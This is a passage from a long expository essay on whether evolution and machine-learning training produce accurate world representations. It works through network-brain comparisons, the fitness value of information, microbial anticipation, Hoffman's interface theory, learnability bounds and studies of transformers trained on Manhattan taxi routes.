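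Yamins and Nayebi report that, in studies of sight, hearing and language, networks that perform better on their own tasks generally predict brain activity better. Early layers often best predict early visual areas, and later layers best predict later ones. Networks trained only to classify photographs also develop units that respond to edges at particular angles, as many cells in the primary visual cortex do. None of these networks was trained on brain data, so the results are hard to explain as coincidence. They fit the view that a hard task has few good solutions.

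*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats comparisons between networks and brains as a test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If networks approach a common representation of reality as they improve, and brains have that representation too, then larger and more capable networks should match brains more closely. But other explanations also predict this closer match.

Networks may also be alike because they learn from similar data. Most vision networks learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language networks learn from sentences that people produced. A language network and a human listener may respond alike because both have learned the statistics of human language, even if they use them for different purposes. Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Colin Conwell and colleagues, which found that training data had a large effect on how well networks matched brains.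 They also note that researchers often try to imitate human abilities, and that available hardware favours certain designs. Both of these influences would make networks more alike, or more like brains, for reasons that wouldn't apply to every capable agent.

Another explanation is that the comparison is too permissive. If a network had a separate unit for each of the four situations the robots distinguish, a weighted sum of those units could reproduce any pattern of responses to the four situations, so it would fit every cell in every brain. Testing on new images guards against this extreme case, but a network with many varied units still has an advantage, because some of them are likely to help predict almost anything. Even untrained networks often predict brain activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. Yamins and Nayebi argue that the matching order of layers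 and areas counts against this explanation, because a network that was merely rich in features wouldn't be expected to match the visual areas in sequence. That is a good argument where the order holds, but they acknowledge that it doesn't hold everywhere and that language may be an exception.

Different measures also rank networks differently. Soni and colleagues scored networks against brain data by three common methods, including linear prediction and CKA. Yamins and Nayebi report correlations of 0.73, 0.67 and 0.64 between the methods' scores, so any two methods shared about half of their variation or less. Some of this disagreement may come from differences that don't matter to the task. If robot A kept nine copies of its bridge cell, it would make the same bets, but a change in the bridge would move its memory three times as far as a change in the festival. This would affect CKA, while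 a linear prediction could ignore the extra copies. Yamins and Nayebi show how to correct for such duplication, and they suggest that the field stop looking for the one right measure. That advice seems premature, because their theorems make the choice unimportant only for minimal networks on hard tasks, and nobody has measured how close brains or large networks are to being minimal.

To show that shared tasks produce the match, an experimenter would have to vary the task while keeping the training data the same. Cao and Yamins recommend difficult, natural tasks for comparing networks with brains, because easy ones can be solved in too many ways. But a more natural task usually comes with more natural images, so if replacing simple shapes with photographs improves the match with the brain, either the harder task or the more natural images could be responsible.

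## Does natural selection favour accurate representations?

If brains and artificial networks represent the world alike, the reason may be that both represent it accurately. But natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and an animal might do that with a distorted picture of its surroundings. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that distortion is almost certain. In simple cases, biologists can also calculate how much a lineage benefits from information.

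### What a forecast is worth to a plant

Suppose each year is wet or dry with equal probability. A plant makes some seeds suited to wet years and others suited to dry years. Only the seeds that match the year grow up and reproduce, leaving w seeds each.

A lineage that makes only wet-year seeds dies out in the first dry year. Because the size of a lineage multiplies from year to year, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of its yearly growth. If x is the fraction of wet-year seeds, this average is

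½ log₂(xw) + ½ log₂((1 − x)w),

which is highest at x = ½. The best lineage therefore splits its seeds equally, loses half of them every year, and grows by log₂ w − 1 doublings a year.

Now suppose the plants can sense a cue, such as soil temperature, that predicts the weather correctly 90% of the time. A lineage that trusted the cue completely would die out the first time it was wrong. The best lineage makes 90% of its seeds the type that the cue favours. It keeps 90% of its seeds in nine years out of ten and 10% in the other year, so its growth is

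log₂ w + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = log₂ w − 0.47.

The cue adds 0.53 doublings a year, and after ten years the lineage is about 40 times larger than one without the cue.

This gain equals the mutual information between the cue and the weather, which is the average amount by which the cue reduces uncertainty about the weather. The weather's entropy is 1 bit before the cue and averages 0.47 bits afterwards, so the cue removes 0.53 bits. The gain does not depend on w, the number of seeds per plant.

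John Kelly proved the betting version of this result in 1956. A private tip can raise the growth rate of a gambler's wealth by at most the amount of information in the tip. Bergstrom and Lachmann applied the idea to evolution in *The fitness value of information*, and published a later version with Matina Donaldson-Matasci in 2010. They define the fitness value of information as the largest loss of fitness that natural selection would favour in exchange for it.

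The gain equals the information only if the lineage hedges, making some seeds of each type both with and without the cue. If seeds of the wrong type leave half as many offspring instead of none, hedging helps only when the chance of a wet year is between one third and two thirds.

| Seeds of the wrong type | Chance of a wet year | Cue | Information (bits) | Gain (doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
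| Leave no offspring | 50% | 90% reliable | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Leave half as many | 50% | 60% reliable | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Leave half as many | 50% | 90% reliable | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Leave half as many | 80% | Changes the chance to 70% or 90% | 0.05 | 0 |

In the last row, wet-year seeds are the best choice whatever the cue, so the lineage gains nothing by sensing it.

In all these cases, the gain cannot exceed the information. To prove this for a perfect cue, Bergstrom and Lachmann imagine an uninformed lineage that uses the same strategies as an informed one, in the same proportions. If there are two equally likely cues, half of the uninformed seeds follow the right strategy each year by chance. The uninformed lineage can therefore fall behind by at most one doubling a year, whatever the payoffs are.

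The limit gives a small selection argument. If a lineage outgrows its best uninformed rival by half a doubling a year, its cue must carry at least half a bit about the weather, whatever mechanism detects it. However, this assumes that all members of the lineage receive the same cue. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) shows that a cue raises fitness on average by more than its mutual information if each organism senses it separately. If each seed had its own 90% reliable sensor, with independent errors, about 90% of the seeds would match the weather every year. The lineage would gain log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 doublings a year, although no seed would have more than 0.53 bits of information about the weather.

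Nobody seems to have established how close living things come to these limits. *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) left future experiments to test whether real bacteria reach the maximum advantage. *The Physics of Life* (2025) still says only that researchers could adapt continuous-flow reactors to make such measurements.

### Microbes that prepare for the next change

There is better evidence that microbes use one change in their surroundings to prepare for another. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, first simulated the evolution of networks of genes and proteins. Making the protein that harvests food used a lot of energy, so a simulated cell did best if it made the protein only when food was about to arrive. In one difficult environment, food appeared shortly after either of two signals, but not after both together. Some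 networks evolved to follow this rule, and the fittest needed only 11 of its 31 links to follow it.

The researchers then studied *E. coli*, the bacterium whose chemical memory of sugar served as an example of integral control. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth, the temperature rises immediately, and oxygen falls later as the cell moves into the gut. When the researchers warmed the bacteria from 25°C to 37°C in the laboratory but kept oxygen plentiful, the cells still turned down their genes for using oxygen. Across the whole genome, the response to losing oxygen had a correlation of 0.39 with the response to warming, but only −0.06 with the response to ultraviolet light and 0.11 with the response to osmotic stress.

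Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested whether the cell's chemistry forces the two responses to occur together. They grew bacteria in an environment that reversed the natural pattern, so that oxygen rose 40 minutes after each rise in temperature. In fewer than 100 generations, the population's growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions increased by more than half. The correlation between the two responses, measured 44 minutes after warming, fell from 0.39 to 0.06. This is good evidence that the cell's chemistry didn't require the link and that selection can remove it when it is harmful.

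It is weaker evidence that the link evolved for prediction. Tagkopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some unknown feature of wild habitats could have produced it. The link also works in reverse, with a loss of oxygen turning on genes for coping with heat, although warming comes first in nature. They suggest the cell may also use the two changes together to confirm where it is.

Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, looked for one-way responses in *E. coli*, which meets the sugar lactose before maltose as it travels through the gut. If the cell were preparing for maltose, lactose should turn on some of the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose should not turn on those for lactose. They found this pattern, and cells grew better on maltose if they had been on lactose first. Strains that had spent 500 generations with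 lactose but no maltose largely lost the response, which suggests that it is a burden when maltose never comes. *Biological Prescience* points out that the researchers didn't directly measure how much sooner the maltose enzymes were ready.

Mitchell and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in wine yeast. This yeast faces heat and alcohol during fermentation, then damage from reactive oxygen when it switches to respiration. Exposure to the early stresses protected it against the later one, but not much the other way round. However, heat itself increases a cell's production of reactive oxygen, so a heated cell might only be reacting to damage already under way. *Thoughts on the evolution of Core Environmental Responses in yeasts* concludes that this can't be the whole explanation, because heat doesn't trigger the same response in *Candida albicans*, another yeast.

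Preparing for a change also reduces a cell's fitness by some amount C each time the first signal comes, but increases it by B if the second change follows, which happens with probability p. Preparing therefore increases fitness on average only if pB is greater than C. If B is five times C, a cell should prepare when maltose follows lactose more than 20% of the time. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* suggests that the strategy may be widespread, because a falling level of a preferred nutrient is a reliable sign that it will run out. The evidence for *E. coli* is still limited. A 2022 follow-up, *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, counts only two earlier studies reporting anticipation in this species.

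Tagkopoulos and colleagues describe the evolved networks as internal representations and compare the process to associative learning. The Weizmann Institute's *Bacteria can plan ahead*, a news article about Mitchell's work, describes the microbes' networks as "hard-wired". "Hard-wired" fits the evidence better, because the association changed over many generations of selection and neither study shows a single cell learning it. If maltose stopped following lactose, a cell that encountered lactose would still prepare for maltose.

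The link also contains far less than a world model. It connects one observation to one response, and the cell can't use it for anything else. If selection preserved the link, an observer who knows C and B can infer only that p was usually above C/B. The delivery robot's choice at a single bridge reveals the same kind of information. Even the simulated network with two signals needs only a table with four rows, one for each combination of signals.

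### Fitness Beats Truth

A bacterium's response can be useful without resembling anything in its surroundings, and Hoffman thinks the same is true of human perception. He compares what we see to icons on a computer desktop. A folder icon is useful because it hides the circuits and voltages, and it doesn't resemble anything inside the computer. According to his interface theory of perception, even space, time and physical objects are part of the interface.

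The theory has support from a theorem called Fitness Beats Truth, which Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues published in 2021. It compares two ways of choosing with the same senses. *Functional contextual implementation of an evolutionary, entropy-based, and embodied free energy framework* explains them with an animal that has to choose a territory:

- With the "truth" strategy, the animal works out which state of the world is most likely, given what it senses. It treats that state as certain and chooses the territory whose most likely state has the highest payoff.
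- With the "fitness-only" strategy, it weights the payoff of every possible state by that state's probability, and chooses the territory with the highest expected payoff.

For example, suppose the first territory has a 0.6 probability of being rich, with a payoff of 10, and a 0.4 probability of hiding a predator, with a payoff of 0. The second is certain to be mediocre, with a payoff of 7. The truth strategy treats the first territory as rich and chooses it, for an average payoff of 6. The fitness-only strategy chooses the second and gets 7.

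The theorem shows that if we draw the payoffs and the prior probabilities of world states at random from all the possibilities, the fitness-only strategy is strictly better with a probability of at least (|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1), where |X| is the number of different percepts the animal can have. This bound is one half for five percepts and 98% for 101. For two percepts it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* gives the single-celled organism *Euglena* as an example of a creature with two percepts.

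The fitness-only strategy can never do worse than the truth strategy, because it maximises expected payoff by definition. The truth strategy loses in the example because it ignores the 40% chance of a predator, which is also a fact about the territory. An animal that represented both probabilities accurately and then calculated its expected payoff would make the same choice as the fitness-only animal. The theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but a poor one against accurate perception.

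If the payoffs never change, the fitness-only animal still needs to store only the numbers 6 and 7, not what they mean. But if a second goal gave different payoffs to the same territories, those numbers wouldn't help with that goal, and the animal would need the probabilities. Wentworth's repair of the Good Regulator theorem depends on a variety of goals in the same way.

### How often payoffs follow the order of the world

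In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) make a related argument that doesn't involve the two strategies. They ask whether payoffs preserve the structure of the world. They call a perception veridical if it preserves such structure, as loudness does by increasing with the strength of a sound wave. If more of a resource is always better, an animal with only two percepts does well to see "more" and "less". But humans can survive only if the proportion of oxygen in the air is neither too low nor too high. An animal with two percepts then does better to see "safe" and "unsafe", with "unsafe" covering both extremes. Its perception therefore doesn't preserve the order of oxygen levels.

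Prakash and colleagues then calculate what proportion of all possible payoff assignments preserve order. If a resource has 11 levels and each can have any of 11 payoffs, there are 11¹¹, or about 285 billion, ways to assign the payoffs. The payoff never falls as the resource increases in only 352,716 of them, or about one in 800,000. This proportion approaches zero as the numbers of levels and payoffs grow. Prakash and colleagues prove similar results for three other kinds of structure, including the one that describes rotations, and conclude that natural selection almost surely makes our perceptions of these structures non-veridical.

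This count treats every assignment as equally likely, including those in which the payoff jumps at random from one level to the next. Real payoffs are usually similar for similar levels, but this alone doesn't refute the argument, because a smooth payoff can still peak in the middle, as it does for oxygen.

A better objection is that a percept can leave things out without being false. The Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory*, a commentary on Hoffman's work, makes this point about our inability to see X-rays. The animal that sees "unsafe" can't tell too little oxygen from too much, but it isn't mistaken. Hoffman and Prakash themselves grant in *Objects of consciousness* (2014) that percepts carry genuine information about fitness, and that fitness can count as an aspect of objective reality.

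### One perceptual system, many goals

Both arguments consider one payoff function at a time. Prakash and colleagues recognise that payoffs depend on what an animal is doing (eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala but are no use to one looking for a mate), but they fix the animal, its state and its action before counting. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when one perceptual system has to serve many goals.

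Their example is a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools and eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh ones. With some simple payoffs, it looks like this:

| Salt in the pool | Payoff for laying eggs | Payoff for feeding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Medium | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A frog that only lays eggs needs to distinguish medium pools from the rest. A frog that also feeds needs to tell all three levels apart, because any two levels call for different choices under at least one goal. If it perceived the average payoff instead, low and medium pools would look the same, and it would often lay its eggs in fresh water.

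The frog could also avoid the problem if the pools looked different when it was hungry. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision doesn't work this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, so what we know doesn't change what we see. Psychologists disagree about how much goals can influence perception, and Berke and colleagues say their argument depends on goals having no such influence.

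Their simulations closely followed those that had supported the interface theory. A resource came in 11 ordered levels, and each agent saw each level as red or green. An agent counted as veridical if a single boundary separated its red levels from its green ones, for example with levels 1 to 5 red and 6 to 11 green. Each payoff function was a smooth curve that rose and then fell. In each of 100 rounds, the agents received one of these functions as their goal, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff, and chose a resource of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their colour assignments with occasional mutations. Each population had 1,000 agents, and the researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of goals.

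| Goals | Simulations in which the most common system was veridical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |
| 2, with nearly identical payoffs | About 10% |
| 2, with payoffs that half overlap | 91% |
| 2, with very different payoffs | 100% |

The last three rows come from separate, shorter simulations with less sharply peaked payoffs, so they aren't directly comparable with the first four. Still, they show that two sufficiently different goals can be enough. With 2,000 goals, 82% of the final agents divided the levels almost evenly, into five and six. Only about 1% of the possible systems were veridical, so veridical systems had no initial advantage.

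These results undermine the inference from the earlier simulations, but they don't establish Berke and colleagues' conclusion that humans "perceive the world as it is". A veridical agent in the simulations knows only which side of a line a resource is on. Which side is red doesn't matter, because each agent works out afresh which colour is better for each goal. The simulations favour putting neighbouring levels into the same category. An agent with 11 colours could assign them in any order and still choose perfectly, so success at these tasks would not require its percepts to have the same order as the world. The example of robots with equivalent but differently arranged memories supports the same conclusion about representational match.

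The agents also have a lot of accurate information about the world that neither learning nor selection had to produce. They know which levels look red to them and what every level is worth under the current goal. Berke and colleagues restrict their claim to cases where similar resources have similar payoffs. They also note that an animal with more perceptual dimensions than goals could devote a separate interface to each goal.

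Hoffman and Manish Singh considered multiple goals in 2012. They saw "no principled reason why" more fitness functions would make perception accurate, but left the question open until someone built detailed models. Berke and colleagues have now built one. Later statements of the interface theory repeat the original reasoning. *Fusions of Consciousness*, from 2023, denies that perceiving the truth must make an animal fitter. *Interfacing consciousness*, from 2024, infers from the 2020 theorems that the probability that an apple really exists where we see one is almost certainly zero. It includes an agent's possible actions in its definition of payoffs, but this doesn't show that one set of percepts can serve all those actions without tracking the world.

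Prakash and colleagues raise the deeper objection that physical measurements are themselves observations and so can't show what the world is like apart from observers. On this view, using 11 ordered levels in the simulations already assumes too much. The objection may be right, but the simulations that supported the interface theory used the same 11 levels.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about which tasks perception has to serve. If each percept serves a single goal, and any pattern of payoffs is as likely as any other, there is little reason to expect percepts to follow the structure of the world. An animal has to keep more of that structure when the same percepts serve many different goals and payoffs vary smoothly. Berke and colleagues suggest that the interface theory may be right about dung beetles, which may use a ball of dung for only one goal. Even for humans, the argument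 for accurate percepts covers only the features of the world that some goal depends on.

### When ignorance is better

In *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with environmental complexity. By complexity he meant variety, such as conditions that change from place to place or year to year. This proposal, the environmental complexity thesis, fits the examples of the seeds and the frog. An animal has nothing to find out if its surroundings never change, and it has more to gain from telling situations apart when its problems are more varied.

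But complexity doesn't always favour cognition, because there may be a better way to deal with it. Suppose the plant can also make a hardy seed that leaves 80% as many offspring as a perfectly matched one in any weather. A lineage that makes only hardy seeds grows by log₂ w − 0.32 doublings a year. This is faster than the log₂ w − 0.47 of the lineage with the 90% reliable cue, and it requires no information. A lineage with both the hardy seed and the cue does best by making half its seeds hardy and half the type the cue favours, which gives log₂ w − 0.27. So although the weather is as varied as before, the hardy seed reduces the value of the cue from 0.53 doublings a year to 0.05.

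Collecting and using information also takes resources. According to *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, biologists have shown that information that takes no resources can never reduce an organism's fitness, because the organism can ignore it. Information that does take resources can reduce fitness. If growing a sensor uses up a fraction c of the plant's seeds each year, the lineage gains only if log₂(1 − c) plus the value of the cue is positive. For the 90% reliable cue, the sensor can use up to 31% of the seeds before the lineage is worse off for growing it, but if the plant has hardy seeds, that limit falls below 4%.

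For animals, much of the burden of representing the world accurately comes from nervous tissue. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, and an animal has to grow its brain before it can use it. David Marr, who founded the computational study of vision, thought that a detailed description of the visible world made an animal's behaviour more flexible but required a larger brain and slower processing. These demands may also partly explain Wentworth's observation that organisms which stay in one place don't usually evolve brains. They have fewer choices that information could improve, but nerve cells would still use energy.

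Extra accuracy may also help less as accuracy increases. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) mathematically models individuals in a fluctuating environment and finds that each additional bit of information adds less to the population's growth than the one before. If every bit takes the same resources to acquire, selection should stop increasing accuracy well before perception is perfect.

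These resource demands are a better argument for perceptual shortcuts than the Fitness Beats Truth theorem. An essay published by Edge points out that a shortcut suited to an animal's niche can beat accurate perception by saving time and energy, and that camouflage works because so many animals rely on such shortcuts. Berke and colleagues' simulations can't test this argument because they assume that every perceptual system needs the same amount of resources. Berke and colleagues do suggest that a veridical system's single dividing line might take fewer resources to build than several lines, which would favour accuracy in their set-up. But resource demands could easily count against accuracy in an animal that needs many fine distinctions.

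How often each goal arises also matters. Suppose the weather affects the plant's seeds in only one year out of fifty, but the plant has to maintain its sensor every year. Without hardy seeds, the 90% reliable cue adds an average of about 0.01 doublings a year, so the sensor increases growth only if maintaining it takes less than 0.7% of the seeds. A lineage without the sensor would lose half of its seeds in that one year, but over the fifty years it could still outgrow a lineage with a perfectly reliable sensor.

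## Will evolution or training find the structure that success requires?

The calculations about seeds and cues compare lineages that already exist. They show that a plant with a good sensor would outgrow its rivals, but not that any mutation would produce the sensor. Selection arguments have the same gap. Even if every successful agent must have some property P, evolution or training may never produce a successful agent.

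That failure is at least easy to detect, because the agent fails its tests. The case is harder when agents with P and agents without it both pass every test. Selecting for success then favors neither kind, so the result depends on which kind the search tends to find.

### Rules that evolution can and can't reach

In 2009, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published a theory of which behaviours evolution can reach in a reasonable time. In his model, an organism has a rule that maps conditions to actions, and each generation contains slight variants of the current rule. Selection compares the variants only by how often their actions are right overall. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process gets close to the best rule without an enormous population or number of generations.

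Suppose a delivery robot has to decide each day whether to take the river road. Three conditions matter: the bridge is open, the road is dry and the market is closed. Each holds on half of all days, independently of the others. In one town, the river road is right if all three conditions hold. In another, stranger town, it is right if an odd number of them hold. The table shows how often the robot is right if its rule has the correct form but considers only some of the conditions.

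| Conditions considered | Town where all must hold | Town where an odd number must hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 50% |
| One | 62.5% | 50% |
| Two | 87.5% | 50% |
| Three | 100% | 100% |

In the ordinary town, each added condition improves the score, so selection can build the rule one step at a time. In the strange town, a robot whose rule is missing just one condition scores no better than a coin flip. If 40 conditions might matter, there are about a trillion possible odd-number rules, and selection has no guidance until it finds the right one by chance. Valiant proved that when all combinations of conditions are equally likely, "all must hold" rules are evolvable and odd-number rules aren't.

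The odd-number rule is short, and the robot's experience contains enough information to find it. A learner that could examine each day separately would need only slightly more than 40 days, because each day gives one equation and ordinary algebra can solve the equations. Selection can't do this because it uses only the total score. Every perfect robot in the strange town must respond to all the relevant conditions, but it would be a mistake to predict that evolution will produce such a robot.

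### What a finite test supports

Suppose the search does return a robot that completes all n deliveries the owner draws at random to test it. If its failure rate on such deliveries were above ε, its chance of completing all n would be less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.003, this bound is 5%, so the owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than 0.3%.

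That calculation assumes that the owner tested only one robot. An owner who tries a million designs and keeps one that passes has given a bad design a million chances to be lucky. If N is the number of designs the search could have returned and δ is the acceptable probability of being misled, the limit on the failure rate becomes

ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With a million designs, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 deliveries, the formula limits the failure rate to (13.8 + 3.0)/1,000, or 1.7%. For a network with a million adjustable bits, ln N is about 693,000, so the formula guarantees nothing without more tests than that. If the search can return only designs that fit in 1,000 bits, the limit is 0.7% with 100,000 tests. Real networks often do much better than this crude bound, but it explains why learning theorists care about simplicity.

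The bound covers new deliveries drawn from the same mix as the tests, but not kinds of delivery that could never have appeared in them, because the proof uses only the robot's chance of failing on that mix. If no street was closed during the tests, a robot that gets lost whenever a street closes had the same chance of passing as one that copes. If the mix changes but no delivery becomes more than ten times as common as before, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, from 1.7% to 17%.

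### Two robots with the same score

In the town with 40 junctions, one robot can make every delivery using a table of turns, and another can do it using a stored street map. Only the size of such tables matters here, though philosophers use them to ask whether behaviour can prove intelligence.

The table needs an entry for each combination of current junction and destination, and each entry takes 2 bits because there are four possible directions. The map records where each direction leads from each junction. For a real city, we can use the graph of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

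| Place | Table of turns | Street map |
|---|---|---|
| 40 junctions, 4 directions | 3,120 bits | 960 bits |
| 80 junctions, 4 directions | 12,640 bits | 2,240 bits |
| Manhattan, 8 directions | 63 million bits | 0.48 million bits |

Finding the shortest routes in Manhattan also requires street lengths, which would add about 0.16 million bits at 16 bits each. The table grows with the square of the number of junctions, while the map grows only slightly faster than that number.

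For a short round, however, memorising routes takes less storage. A recording of one six-turn route needs 24 bits, 12 for the turns and 12 for the start and destination. Forty recordings therefore take as much storage as the whole map, and the map also needs a program to find routes on it. A search that favours short descriptions would give recordings to a robot with ten customers and a map to one that serves the whole town.

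There is a simple reason to expect such a preference. Suppose a solution works as long as certain bits of the robot's memory have the right values, and the other bits can be anything. If the map fixes 960 bits and the table fixes 3,120, then 2^2,160 times as many memory settings contain the map as contain the table. Someone who drew settings at random until one passed would almost certainly get a map. But evolution and training move in small steps from a starting point instead of drawing at random, so a short solution may be as hard to reach as the odd-number rule.

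When a street closes, the robot with the map can erase that street and search again, but the robot with the table needs a new entry for every journey that used the street. If every street was open in all the tests, the scores don't reflect this difference.

### When simple tasks favour the right variables

*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies how a preference for simplicity affects a network's internal variables. In its set-up, hidden yes-or-no variables generate everything the network observes, and different combinations of them always produce different observations. A network has learned the world model, in the paper's sense, if its internal variables are the hidden ones, apart from some simple change. The main theorem allows only two changes, reordering the variables and swapping yes with no.

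This standard is strict, as shown by the robot that stored facts about a bridge and a festival in two memory cells. It counts as having learned the world model if each cell holds one fact, but not if the second cell records whether exactly one of the facts is true.

The measure of complexity is called degree. Yes is written as −1 and no as +1, so if b stands for an open bridge and f for a festival, "exactly one is true" is the product b × f. Every function of the hidden variables is a weighted sum of such products, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product. A network's total complexity is the degree of its internal variables plus the degrees of the rules that turn them into answers. The theorems assume that training finds the network with the lowest total complexity among those that make no errors.

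Shared internal variables never lower the total complexity when there is only one task, so a network may as well compute the answer directly. They can lower it when there are many tasks, just as a map does when the robot has many routes. If there are 20 hidden variables, a combined reduction of more than 20², or 400, over all tasks is enough. For example, 201 tasks would be enough if the shared variables lowered the degree of each by two.

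This doesn't settle which variables the network will share. Theorem 4.4 shows that if tasks are sampled uniformly from everything one could ask about the hidden variables, then as the number of tasks grows, all arrangements that keep the information become equally complex on average. For example, there are 16 possible yes-or-no rules about the robot's two facts. "Is there a festival?" has degree 1 in the plain arrangement and degree 2 in the mixed one, while "Is exactly one true?" has degree 2 in the plain arrangement and degree 1 in the mixed one. The average degree over all 16 rules is 1.5 in both arrangements, because changing the arrangement only changes which rules have a low degree.

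In Theorem 4.8, simple tasks get extra weight. For each task, a maximum degree is drawn first, with some chance of every value from 1 to d, and then a task is drawn uniformly from those up to that degree. In the example, six rules have degree 0 or 1 in the plain arrangement: always yes, always no, and the four that report one of the facts or its opposite. Their average degree is 0.67 in that arrangement and 1 in the mixed one. If half of the robot's tasks come from these six and half from all 16, the overall averages are 1.08 and 1.25, so the least complex network keeps the two facts separate. With an unlimited number of tasks, even a slight preference for simple ones is enough to produce this result.

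The theorem is an advance because low regret and limited memory couldn't favour either arrangement. But "simple" means simple in terms of the hidden variables. If the common tasks were simple in terms of the mixed cells, the same reasoning would lead to the mixed cells. The theorem therefore shows that training finds the variables that make its tasks simple, and the assumption about tasks ensures that these are the variables that generated the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs some tasks whose answer is just one of the hidden variables. These tasks need only a tiny probability when there are many variables, and Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the theorem often holds without them.

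They prove that learning the hidden variables can help on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network trains only on cases in which few of the variables are yes, and is then tested on every combination. On certain odd-number tasks that the hidden variables make much simpler, a network that uses those variables has no error, while the simplest direct solution has a mean squared error above 1, which is worse than always answering zero.

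What counts as simple also depends on the network's design. Many networks use units that replace negative values with zero, so the network's output consists of straight pieces. Such a network can fit x² closely between −1 and 1, but beyond its last bend it must continue in a straight line. If that line leaves the curve at x = 1 with the curve's slope, it reaches only 5 at x = 3, where x² is 9. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the units with ones that returned their input unchanged or squared it, and the network extrapolated much better. A similar change to a transformer, the design behind most language models, improved its predictions of how thrown and colliding objects move at speeds and sizes absent from the training data. Both versions of the transformer had almost no training error, so the improvement came from the design. These experiments were small, and they measured prediction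 outside the training range rather than whether the networks recovered hidden variables.

### How evolution can prepare for new environments

Natural selection can't favor an organism for being ready for an environment that hasn't arrived. In 2008, Merav Parter, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules to show how such readiness can still evolve. When populations evolved under changing goals built from the same sub-goals, they adapted readily to new goals, as long as these combined the familiar sub-goals in new ways. Random mutations in those populations had become more likely to be useful.

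In 2017, Kostas Kouvaris and colleagues explained such results with ideas from machine learning. In their simulations, networks of genes controlled how each organism's body developed. Suppose an animal has four body parts that can each be long or short, which allows 16 shapes, and its past environments favoured three of those shapes. One kind of development has in effect memorised the three, so mutations only switch the animal between them. Another lets each part vary independently, so mutations can also produce the other 13. Both are equally fit in the old environments, but a new environment may require a fourth shape.

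Learning theorists call the memorising outcome overfitting. Kouvaris and colleagues found that biological equivalents of the remedies for it, such as noise in the environment and pressure for simpler development, helped their organisms adapt to new environments. A connection cost, like the one that made Clune and colleagues' networks modular, is one form of pressure for simpler development.

None of this requires foresight, because the past and new environments come from the same family. Both studies are simulations, and the researchers designed them that way. An environment that needs a fifth body part would be like the closed street that never appeared in the robot's tests.

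### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Two studies led by Keyon Vafa became well-known examples of networks that succeed without the expected structure. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a graph of Manhattan to predict the next direction, given a start and a destination. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and some from random walks.

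The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time when tested on pairs of starts and destinations that weren't in the training data. But the map the researchers drew from the random-walk network's routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and needed flyovers to cross other streets. They concluded that all the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

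The researchers also used two more precise measures. Distinction recall tests whether a network's predictions reflect the different continuations possible from two different situations, so a low score suggests aliasing. Compression precision tests whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same situation. In the detour tests, they sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

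| Training routes | Distinction recall | Compression precision | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.20 | 0.10 | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, lengths changed | 0.24 | 0.05 | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of these routes would have no detour. The network completed 66%, which suggests that it failed on almost every route with a detour. This is strong evidence that the network couldn't use a map to recover from a wrong turn.

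However, the training never tested recovery from a wrong turn, so this isn't a failed selection argument. The data contained only shortest routes, so a network that learned them perfectly would treat most legal turns as wrong, which alone would lower its distinction recall. Limited capacity didn't push this network towards a map either, since it had 89 million parameters and a complete table of turns takes only 63 million bits.

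The network trained on random walks, which include many turns away from the destination, handled detours far better. It also had more data and more parameters than the network trained on unaltered shortest routes. But the network trained on 31 million routes with changed street lengths was as large as the random-walk network and still failed. The kind of route therefore seems to matter more than the size of the network. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network could continue after forced moves if it was trained on artificial games but not if it was trained on championship games.

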